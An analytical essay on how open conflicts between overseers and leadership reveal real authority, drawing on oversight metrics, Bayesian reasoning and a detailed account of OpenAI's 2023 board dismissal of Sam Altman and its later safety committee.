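# Conflicts between overseers and leadership as tests of who holds authority

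## What an open conflict can show about an overseer

An overseer is a person or body whose job is to check the decisions of an organisation or government, such as a company board, a review panel or a regulator. Leadership means the people who run the organisation or government, such as a chief executive, a minister or a president, whose decisions the overseer checks or who can overrule the overseer. Many overseers formally hold drastic powers. A board can dismiss the chief executive, and a regulator can shut down a plant. It is much harder to tell whether they could use those powers against determined opposition, because most of the time overseer and leadership want more or less the same thing and the powers aren't tested.

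Overseers and leaders have clashed in public at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; in Canadian nuclear regulation; and in three US federal agencies. In an open conflict like these, the two sides publicly want incompatible things and one of them has to yield. Who yields is evidence about who held the authority, and it is often the best evidence available. Its strength depends on what else could have produced the same result.

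### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide given by a law, contract or company charter, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. As an example, the paper notes that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their own divisions' proposals.

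In their model, the gap between formal and real authority arises because the principal may know less than the agent. The principal (a board, say) has the right to choose among projects, and the agent (the management) investigates them and recommends one. If the principal has learned enough to know which project suits her best, she picks it, whatever the agent recommended. If she hasn't, she approves the agent's proposal, since choosing blindly could turn out worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. This often happens when the principal oversees too many matters or has to decide in a hurry.

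Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who knows what she wants will get it, but that is in doubt when an overseer faces a popular chief executive or a president. So "real authority" here means, more narrowly, the ability to make a decision hold when someone powerful opposes it. An overseer can be well informed and have a clear legal right to decide, yet still lack real authority in this sense, because staff ignore the order or leadership replaces the people who gave it.

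A university thesis jury is an example of an overseer. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside examiners who become involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Suppose, in an invented case, that the rules let the jury fail a thesis, and that the jury has passed every candidate for ten years. It then votes to fail the student of a professor whom the dean badly wants to keep, and the dean announces that the student will graduate anyway. The jury, which has formal authority under the rules, is now in open conflict with the dean, who represents leadership.

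If the dean awards the degree despite the vote, that is an override, in which leadership cancels or refuses an overseer's decision after the overseer has made it. A dean who expected the jury to object might instead have awarded the degree without sending it the thesis. That would be a bypass, in which leadership acts without putting the matter to the overseer. If the student goes home without a degree, the jury had real authority, at least over that degree and in that year, but the ten years of passes look the same in all three cases.

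### Why the usual counts say so little

Routine metrics are regular counts of oversight activity, such as reviews held, recommendations accepted, requests refused, hearings called, money saved, and powers listed in a statute. They are easy to collect and to compare from year to year. But an overseer's power to prevail goes unused while both sides agree, so a count taken in a calm period mostly reflects that agreement.

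A list of statutory powers is the clearest case, because it shows only formal authority and would be the same whether or not anyone obeyed the overseer.

Counts of output have a similar weakness. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, publish a joint tally through their council, CIGIE. For fiscal year 2025 CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* lists 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports, 15,916 closed investigations, 3,957 successful prosecutions and about $65.6 billion in potential savings, or roughly $17 for every dollar of budget. The savings figure for the year before was $71.1 billion, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. From those two totals a reader might guess that the inspectors had a slightly leaner year. Nobody would guess that President Trump had dismissed a whole batch of them in January 2025. The Senate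 Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee counts 19, and by its reckoning those 19 had already identified some $175 billion in potential savings. A good score evidently did not protect them. (It was never meant to measure whether they could be protected, which is rather the point.)

Acceptance rates record what leadership did in response to an overseer, but they don't show whether the overseer could have compelled it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) gives a typical rate of about 77 percent. By March 2026, Congress and federal agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of 2,148 proposals for cutting duplication and cost. GAO has to persuade agencies because it can't order them to adopt its recommendations. Its persuasion is valuable, with financial benefits that GAO puts at about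 $774 billion since 2011. But an overseer that could compel agencies might have the same rate, or a lower one if it asked for harder changes, while an overseer that recommended only what managers already planned to do would have a rate close to 100 percent.

The longest argument over a routine metric concerns the approval rate of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a US court that rules in secret on government requests for intelligence surveillance. Critics called the court a rubber stamp because its judges denied only eleven of the 33,900 requests that federal agencies made between 1979 and 2012. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replied that the approval rate of 99.97 percent cannot show this by itself. Making a request takes time and puts the government's reputation at risk. Government lawyers have made enough requests to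 know what the judges will accept, and the court's staff tell them which way the judge is leaning before they submit the final application. They would therefore stop sending hopeless requests to a strict court, which would then approve nearly everything, just as a lax court would.

Clarke also points to ordinary wiretap requests. Judges approved 99.93 percent of the 50,419 made between 1968 and 2012. Those judges may be rubber stamps too, an objection Clarke grants is credible. Although the comparison doesn't clear the surveillance court, it suggests that the court's approval rate results from one-sided hearings in general, where the judge hears only from the party making the request.

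The court's approval rate depends heavily on the stage at which applications are counted. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance, modifying eight. The administrative office of the federal courts counts applications as the government first proposes them, and includes those for physical searches only. Of the 257 applications counted this way, the judges granted 157 (61 percent), modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. The second set of figures is decent evidence that the judges do some checking, but it doesn't show what would happen if they refused something the government badly wanted and kept refusing.

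A low count of hearings is just as hard to interpret. Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, pointed out that congressional hearings would be rare whether regulatory agencies did as they pleased or Congress controlled them well. Many observers in the 1970s and early 1980s had taken the rarity of hearings as proof of the former. Weingast and Moran compared hearings to a club kept behind the door, which is used less often the better it works as a threat. Their case was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Although the FTC oversees companies, here it is the agency that Congress oversees.

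To tell the two explanations apart, Weingast and Moran had to set the hearings aside and compare the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976 with liberal-voting scores for the senators on its oversight subcommittee. When the subcommittee favored consumer activism, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under newer consumer laws such as the Truth-in-Lending Act, and a smaller share under the old statutes it had relied on in the 1950s. After the 1976 election, almost all of the subcommittee's members changed. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and Congress then held hostile hearings, halted a proposed rule on advertising to children and restricted the commission's powers. Weingast and Moran read this as a new committee reversing the old one's policy, whereas most people saw Congress finally catching up with a runaway agency.

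The correlation comes from a single agency, and a general change in the political climate could explain part of it. That is less likely, though, because the average score of the full Senate hardly moved for a decade. An overseer's influence can therefore be detected without a conflict, but this takes years of comparable decisions and a decent measure of what the overseer wanted, and few boards or review panels leave such records.

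The count that seems to go straight to the point is how often an overseer overrules leadership. Aghion and Tirole suggest it as one measure of real authority, with the warning that people censor their own proposals when they expect a refusal. Their model contains a further problem. In its simplest version the principal overrules the agent only if she knows the merits of the projects and the two of them disagree. Take a diligent board that knows the merits 90 percent of the time and disagrees with management 10 percent of the time. It overrules 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of the proposals it receives. A lazy board that knows the merits 10 percent of the time and disagrees 90 percent of the time overrules 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 9 percent. (These percentages are made up, but nothing in the arithmetic depends on picking odd ones.)

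### How far a win or a loss should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift belief that an overseer has real authority. The shift depends on the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the overseer had real authority to how likely it would be if the overseer had none. All the numbers in the following example are invented to show how the rule works.

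Suppose that 100 of 200 overseers have real authority, so one picked at random has a 50 percent chance of having it. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 with authority have a high acceptance rate, as do 70 of the 100 without it. Of the 150 overseers with a high rate, 80 have authority. Learning that the chosen overseer has a high rate therefore raises the chance of real authority only slightly, from 50 to 53 percent.

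Next suppose that all 200 overseers get into an open conflict with their leadership, and that 60 of the 100 with real authority win, but only 5 of the 100 without it do. An overseer who wins then has a 92 percent chance of having real authority, since 60 of the 65 winners have it. The chance for an overseer who loses is 30 percent, since 40 of the 135 losers have it.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the overseer has real authority | Likelihood if it has none | Belief afterwards, from 50% |
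|---|---|---|---|
| High acceptance rate | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Wins an open conflict | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Loses an open conflict | 40% | 95% | 30% |

A win raises belief that the overseer has authority by 42 percentage points, while a loss lowers it by only 20. On these numbers, an overseer without authority almost never wins, and one with authority is twelve times as likely to. A loss is weaker evidence because an overseer with authority can also lose, by picking a bad moment, botching the procedure or misjudging who will back it. Here that happens four times in ten, so a loss is only about 2.4 times as likely from an overseer without authority as from one with it. A loss also changes belief less because an onlooker should already have expected it, given that 135 of the 200 overseers lose.

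By the same arithmetic, it would take about nineteen years of high acceptance rates to provide as much evidence as one win, even if each year counted as independent evidence, which it doesn't when the same people stay in the same jobs.

The difference between what a win and a loss show depends on the assumed numbers, however, and above all on the 5 percent of conflicts that powerless overseers win. Leaders sometimes give way because they don't much care, or because being seen to give way suits them. If powerless overseers won 30 percent of their conflicts for these reasons, a win would raise belief in an overseer's authority only to 67 percent. If overseers with real authority won 95 percent of the time and powerless ones still won 5 percent, a loss would lower that belief to 5 percent. So how hard each side fought matters a great deal.

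An overseer's authority can also change between conflicts. An overseer that wins one conflict and loses the next comes out at 83 percent on the original numbers, but only if the overseer, its powers and its backing were the same both times. A leader who has lost once has a strong reason to change them before the next conflict.

### What to ask about each conflict

Political scientists have long judged power by contested decisions, and have long disagreed about doing so. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, complained that a believer in a hidden ruling elite can never be proved wrong, because if the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the believer can say that a covert group does, and if that group doesn't rule either, that another group is behind it. Domhoff, a critic, quotes Dahl's rebuke to two rival scholars for failing to examine "an array of specific cases", and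 thinks it made a dispute about substance look like one about method.

Dahl followed his own advice in a study of New Haven, which Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals. These were different people in each field. *Lukes on power* (2010) sums up this view as holding that whoever prevails in the decision has the power. Dahl's critics answered that power can also keep a matter from ever coming up for decision, and this kind of evidence does miss conflicts that never happen. Baldwin defends Dahl on the grounds that the critics attacked only one of his six measures of influence, the ability to initiate proposals and veto others.

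Four questions, the first three close to Dahl's, can be used to compare a conflict at a software company with one at a nuclear regulator.

1. What did each side want? The aims have to be incompatible, and it matters how much leadership cared, since a concession on something trivial is weak evidence. The subject matters too. New Haven is a warning against assuming that an overseer who prevails on one kind of decision would prevail on another.

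2. Which power did the overseer use, and did leadership answer with an override or a bypass? Dismissing an executive, refusing a licence and publishing a critical finding are very different acts. A win with one of them says little about the others. After a bypass there may be no decision by the overseer to point to, so the evidence is what it did once it found out.

3. Who yielded, and under what pressure? Staff may threaten to leave, investors may threaten to withdraw money, or a legislature may change the law. Sometimes the pressure comes from an outside enforcer, meaning a third party, such as a court or an attorney general, that can make leadership comply with an overseer's decision. An overseer that prevails only because a judge stepped in has real authority for as long as judges are willing to step in.

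4. What became of the overseer's people and powers afterwards? Some overseers have removal protection, a rule that leadership may dismiss them only for stated reasons or by a stated procedure. Many have none. If the thesis jury gets its way and the dean appoints a new jury the following autumn, the old jury won the decision and lost the job, and the next jury will have noticed.

An open conflict can show who was able to prevail, but not who was right. A jury that fails an excellent thesis out of spite still has real authority if the degree stays withheld. If a dean overrides the jury, that shows the jury was weak, whether its decision was wise or foolish. The merits affect the outcome mainly through the pressure each side can raise, because an overseer with a poor case, or a good case that it explains badly, tends to have too few allies.

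## OpenAI's board and its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late the following Tuesday it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats. Dismissing the chief executive is about the strongest action a board can take. Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to do it, but people still disagree about whether it could ever have made the dismissal last. Sworn testimony from 2026 helps a good deal in answering that question.

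### The right to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Four years later its leaders set up a commercial subsidiary to raise billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the limit went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. All investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at a time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

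By November 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had put in about $13 billion, a good part of it as cloud computing rather than cash. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the nonprofit owned a partnership that owned most of another company, and Microsoft had a minority stake in that company but no seat on the board. Lead investors in a start-up normally insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing managers. OpenAI's investors also couldn't vote a director out, according to *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023).

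The Charter is a short statement of principles about developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI declared that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning a legal duty to act in humanity's interest. The Charter does not cover how anyone would enforce a dismissal. Someone who read it on 16 November, together with the 2019 announcement, would probably have predicted that if the board lost confidence in Altman, it would remove him, the investors would complain, and he would stay removed.

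Altman had encouraged people to think that the board had authority over him. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark that December in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. On the evening of 20 November, with more than 700 employees threatening to quit, Confino was still explaining that the investors' lack of votes strengthened the board's position.

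A more suspicious reader could have found the weak point in the same documents. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it needed so much money partly for cloud computing and "attracting and retaining talented people". The paperwork could require investors and employees to accept a smaller return, but engineers would still be free to leave.

### Thursday to Tuesday

The board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a Georgetown University center on security and technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary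 of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November.

The directors dismissed Altman in a video call on Friday afternoon, without Brockman, as Fortune (2023) reported. In the statement that OpenAI (2023) posted that day, they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expressed "the utmost confidence" in her. Brockman was to lose the chair but keep his job. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people, including the director of research, were also leaving. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, heard about the dismissal one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Confino cites.

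On Saturday the staff heard several conflicting explanations. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Sutskever told a company meeting the removal was necessary to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI for the benefit of all humanity. To some employees, this sounded like a concern about safety. Later that day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. By then journalists were reporting that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman back.

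The directors also looked for a way to keep Altman out. On Saturday or Sunday they held a call with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever described the call under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

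Murati wanted Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that "their reasoning was completely different from that", but he didn't say what the reasoning was.

On Monday 20 November Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, as Fortune (2023) reported. That evening he told Bloomberg that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI should come to Microsoft. Meanwhile OpenAI's employees were signing a letter to the board. They wrote that they might resign and follow Altman unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. They also said Microsoft had assured them that it had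 jobs for all of them.

News reports give different numbers of signatures, mainly because the number kept growing. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gives an early count. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 out of 700 employees, and Confino more than 700 out of roughly 750. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) puts the final count for Monday at 747 out of 770, or 97 percent. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but couldn't confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it. The other three directors still had not agreed to the letter's demands that night.

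The letter also made one exchange with the board famous. The executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is quite defensible as a reading of the Charter, in which OpenAI promises to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others build beneficial AGI, and even to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to succeeding. But it was a poor way to persuade 770 employees to keep working there.

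Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to the newsletter item *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without seats on the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. The new directors promised an independent review and let Microsoft send a non-voting observer. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee" and thanked Microsoft for having been ready to take them all.

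The decisions to fire Altman, rehire him and appoint new directors were all legally the board's own, so strictly speaking, leadership did not override it. When OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him in 2026, Altman pointed out that the outgoing board had made all three decisions, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Someone who read only the minutes might think that the board was in charge throughout and merely changed its mind.

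### What the directors knew

In November 2023 the public knew little beyond the board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid". Detailed accounts appeared later, including Hagey's in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. In April and May 2026 the former directors and executives testified at a trial in Oakland, California. The plaintiff was Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the organization's charitable purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. The testimony calls for some caution because Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to make Altman look dishonest, Musk owned a competing company, and Murati and Sutskever had each founded one. But the witnesses spoke under oath, and the former directors and executives agreed with one another on the main points.

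Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behavior to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. One of her examples was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, in a deposition quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, remembered the board voicing "extreme concern" over it. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.)

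That launch bypassed the board without defying it, because nobody had consulted the directors. Hagey reports further examples. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, the company's most advanced model. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the board. The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He replied that he got no benefit from it.

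McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When she joined, she thought OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but it depended on the chief executive keeping the board informed. The former directors were in effect accusing Altman of keeping them as ill informed as the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model who has to approve whatever the agent proposes.

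Sutskever had collected the most evidence. He testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He explained in his deposition that he could not act until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. He said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

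The memo looked weaker under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever hadn't checked her accounts with the other people in them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me", and he knew of no other director who had. One section accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the joint safety committee. Sutskever admitted he didn't know whether it had gone there, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew, based on secondhand knowledge, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

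The accusations may still be true. Murati herself testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether she had thought him honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always." Yet she also testified that she had wanted him to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared for the company's survival.

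Altman told the jury that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard. But Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others.

### The review and the verdict

Two bodies could have settled whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and neither did.

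The first was the law firm WilmerHale, which Taylor and Summers hired in December 2023 for the promised review. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had hurried, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had believed that removing him would ease the company's internal problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters on a call that the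 directors had acted in good faith.

OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. WilmerHale confirmed that the statement of 17 November accurately gave the board's reasons, which means that the directors did act because they thought Altman wasn't candid, but the summary contains no finding on whether he was. "Did not mandate removal" is also a weak finding, since a board may dismiss a chief executive whom it isn't obliged to dismiss, and most dismissals are presumably of that kind. The two directors who ran the review owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

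The finding about safety is slightly at odds with the testimony, since some of the directors' examples concerned safety approvals. But the two are compatible if those approvals alarmed the directors because they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, rather than because the models were dangerous. McCauley seems to have meant something like this when she testified that the board's oversight was in doubt at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

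The second body was the court in Oakland, where nine jurors found on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said that he would appeal. Because the case ended on the time limit, the jurors never had to decide whom they believed about November 2023. Even a verdict on the merits would mainly have addressed whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity.

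### Why the decision didn't hold

People disagree about whether OpenAI's board had real authority and lost anyway, like 40 of the hypothetical overseers in the earlier example, or never had any, like the other 95 who lost.

It is among the 95 mainly because the people and the money could leave. Employees ordinarily find it hard to carry out a threat of mass resignation, because each has to find another job and can't be sure that the others will go too. Microsoft solved both problems by offering to hire everybody at once, under Altman and Brockman. Nadella testified that he wanted to stop the two from starting a new company or joining a rival. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors could keep Altman out of OpenAI, but he would then have run much the same team at Microsoft, where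 the nonprofit had no say.

The staff had a financial motive as well as loyalty. *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter commentary from that week, estimated that key employees' profit units would have been worth $10 million or more each. The dismissal seemed to have made the units worthless, and the newsletter predicted that Microsoft would make up the loss with its own shares. That was a guess, and in the end nobody needed the Microsoft pay packages. Still, a large payout that depended on the company's success, and perhaps on Altman's, gave employees a strong reason to sign, whatever they thought of his candor.

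Capital mattered less directly. OpenAI was losing money and needed more capital, and Confino pointed out that Microsoft could have withheld the computing power that ran OpenAI's products. But Nadella said publicly that he intended to keep working with OpenAI whoever ran it. Microsoft's visible contribution was to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

I find Sutskever and Murati's behavior hard to reconcile with the idea that a better explanation would have saved the board.

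Sutskever had written down the board's case and knew it better than anyone. He testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and he still believed the case in 2026. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, but she also wanted Altman back because she feared a collapse. Her motive is slightly less clear-cut, because she asked the directors for a fuller justification and may have wondered whether they knew something she didn't.

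People who think the board threw away its authority can point to almost everything it did after the vote. Its decision took effect immediately on Friday, and Altman was out for four days. In that time the board appointed two interim chief executives, and both asked it for its reasons, as did the rest of the management. According to Hagey, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. Nadella testified that he couldn't get a clear answer from them either, and called the whole thing "amateur city". While the board stayed silent, Lightcap and Shear ruled out one serious reason for the firing after another, until, as Platformer put it, they had all but exonerated Altman.

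Sutskever largely agreed with this criticism. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He also said that he hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", which largely explains why the board had no plan for them. A more careful board might have interviewed the people named in the memo, found an interim chief executive who supported the dismissal, shown Nadella the evidence beforehand and given the staff two or three examples on Friday afternoon. Some of the 747 would presumably not have signed, and OpenAI could have survived losing a fifth of its staff far more easily than losing nearly all of them.

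But careful preparation was risky for this board. Interviewing a dozen executives would very likely have alerted Altman, and Sutskever had kept the memo from him because he expected Altman to shut the discussions down. The majority was also thin, since four of the six directors voted for removal and one switch would have tied the vote. A board that has to hide its plans from the chief executive until it dismisses him is already short of authority, so its haste was partly a symptom of that weakness and not a separate cause of its defeat. The board's silence after Friday is harder to excuse, because Altman knew by then. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati as their source, but that is a guess.

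The timing of the board's surrender also suggests that the staff's threat to leave hurt it more than its own silence did. Executives demanded reasons from the first weekend, but the directors did not give in. Three of them were still holding out on Monday night, and they gave way only after Microsoft had made its offer and nearly the whole staff had signed the letter threatening to leave. Platformer wrote that Monday that the board "was never going to win a fight with [Altman]", even with better communication.

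This board could probably have made a well-prepared dismissal hold against a less popular chief executive, or against Altman if no rival employer had been ready to hire his staff. Its chances against Altman and Microsoft together look poor, however well it prepared. There is real doubt about this because nobody carried out the threat to resign, and the directors could have tested it only by risking the whole company. The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and some people who sign such a letter reconsider when they actually have to leave.

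Within days of Altman's reinstatement, the philosopher Toby Ord said of the board to Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Altman made a similar point on a 2024 podcast, which Musk's lawyer played to the jury. He said the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own kind.

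The people who prevailed in the dispute had a say in who would oversee them. In the days after the dismissal, Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible new directors. He objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, as GeekWire reported from the trial. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him. The board elected Desmond-Hellmann in March 2024, the day it announced the end of the WilmerHale review and gave Altman back his seat. OpenAI kept its 2019 structure until October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit.

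## OpenAI's later safety oversight, 2024 to 2026

The directors who took over OpenAI after November 2023 gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the power to hold back the release of an AI model, which is a narrower power than dismissing the chief executive. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The committee's chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. A sharper conflict over safety came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and they appealed to the committee.

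### From advice to the power to delay

The board created the committee in May 2024. At first, according to OpenAI's announcement, it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (Fortune, 2024). Because the committee could only advise and Altman sat on it, it had hardly any formal authority over him.

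The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, which led to changes in the committee itself. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, called it an independent oversight committee of the board. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Seligman, D'Angelo from the old board, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

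OpenAI wrote that the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee model launches, "including having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Altman had a vote on the full board, and OpenAI didn't specify who would decide whether a concern had been addressed. Five months later, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own and didn't mention the full board.

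Under the 2024 arrangement, the committee gets information from the company's leadership, which briefs it on safety tests before major releases, and from "regular engagement" with people from the safety and security teams. The second source matters a great deal because the old board had relied heavily on Altman for information.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, and state attorneys general police charities. So when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, California and Delaware could bargain. They obtained 20 concessions, set out in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a progress report by lawyers and campaigners who criticized the restructuring, goes through the terms one by one. Five of them concern safety decisions directly:

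- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its task is "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the company.
- It has a contractual right of approval over what the company does on safety and security.
- It may require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a model's release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
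- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.

On paper, this is much stronger than the 2024 version. The committee can now halt a release as well as delay it, and promises from two state governments back it. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Kolter's observation rights include access to all safety-related information, and he is the only person California's memorandum names besides the attorney general. OpenAI's leaders must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. The two attorneys general could therefore act as outside enforcers, which the November 2023 board did not have, or at least did not call on.

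The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, though employees could resist a drastic use of that power, as they did in 2023. Halting a release is less disruptive because nobody loses a job and staff can keep working on the model. The committee therefore has a better chance of enforcing a delay than the old board had of enforcing its dismissal of Altman.

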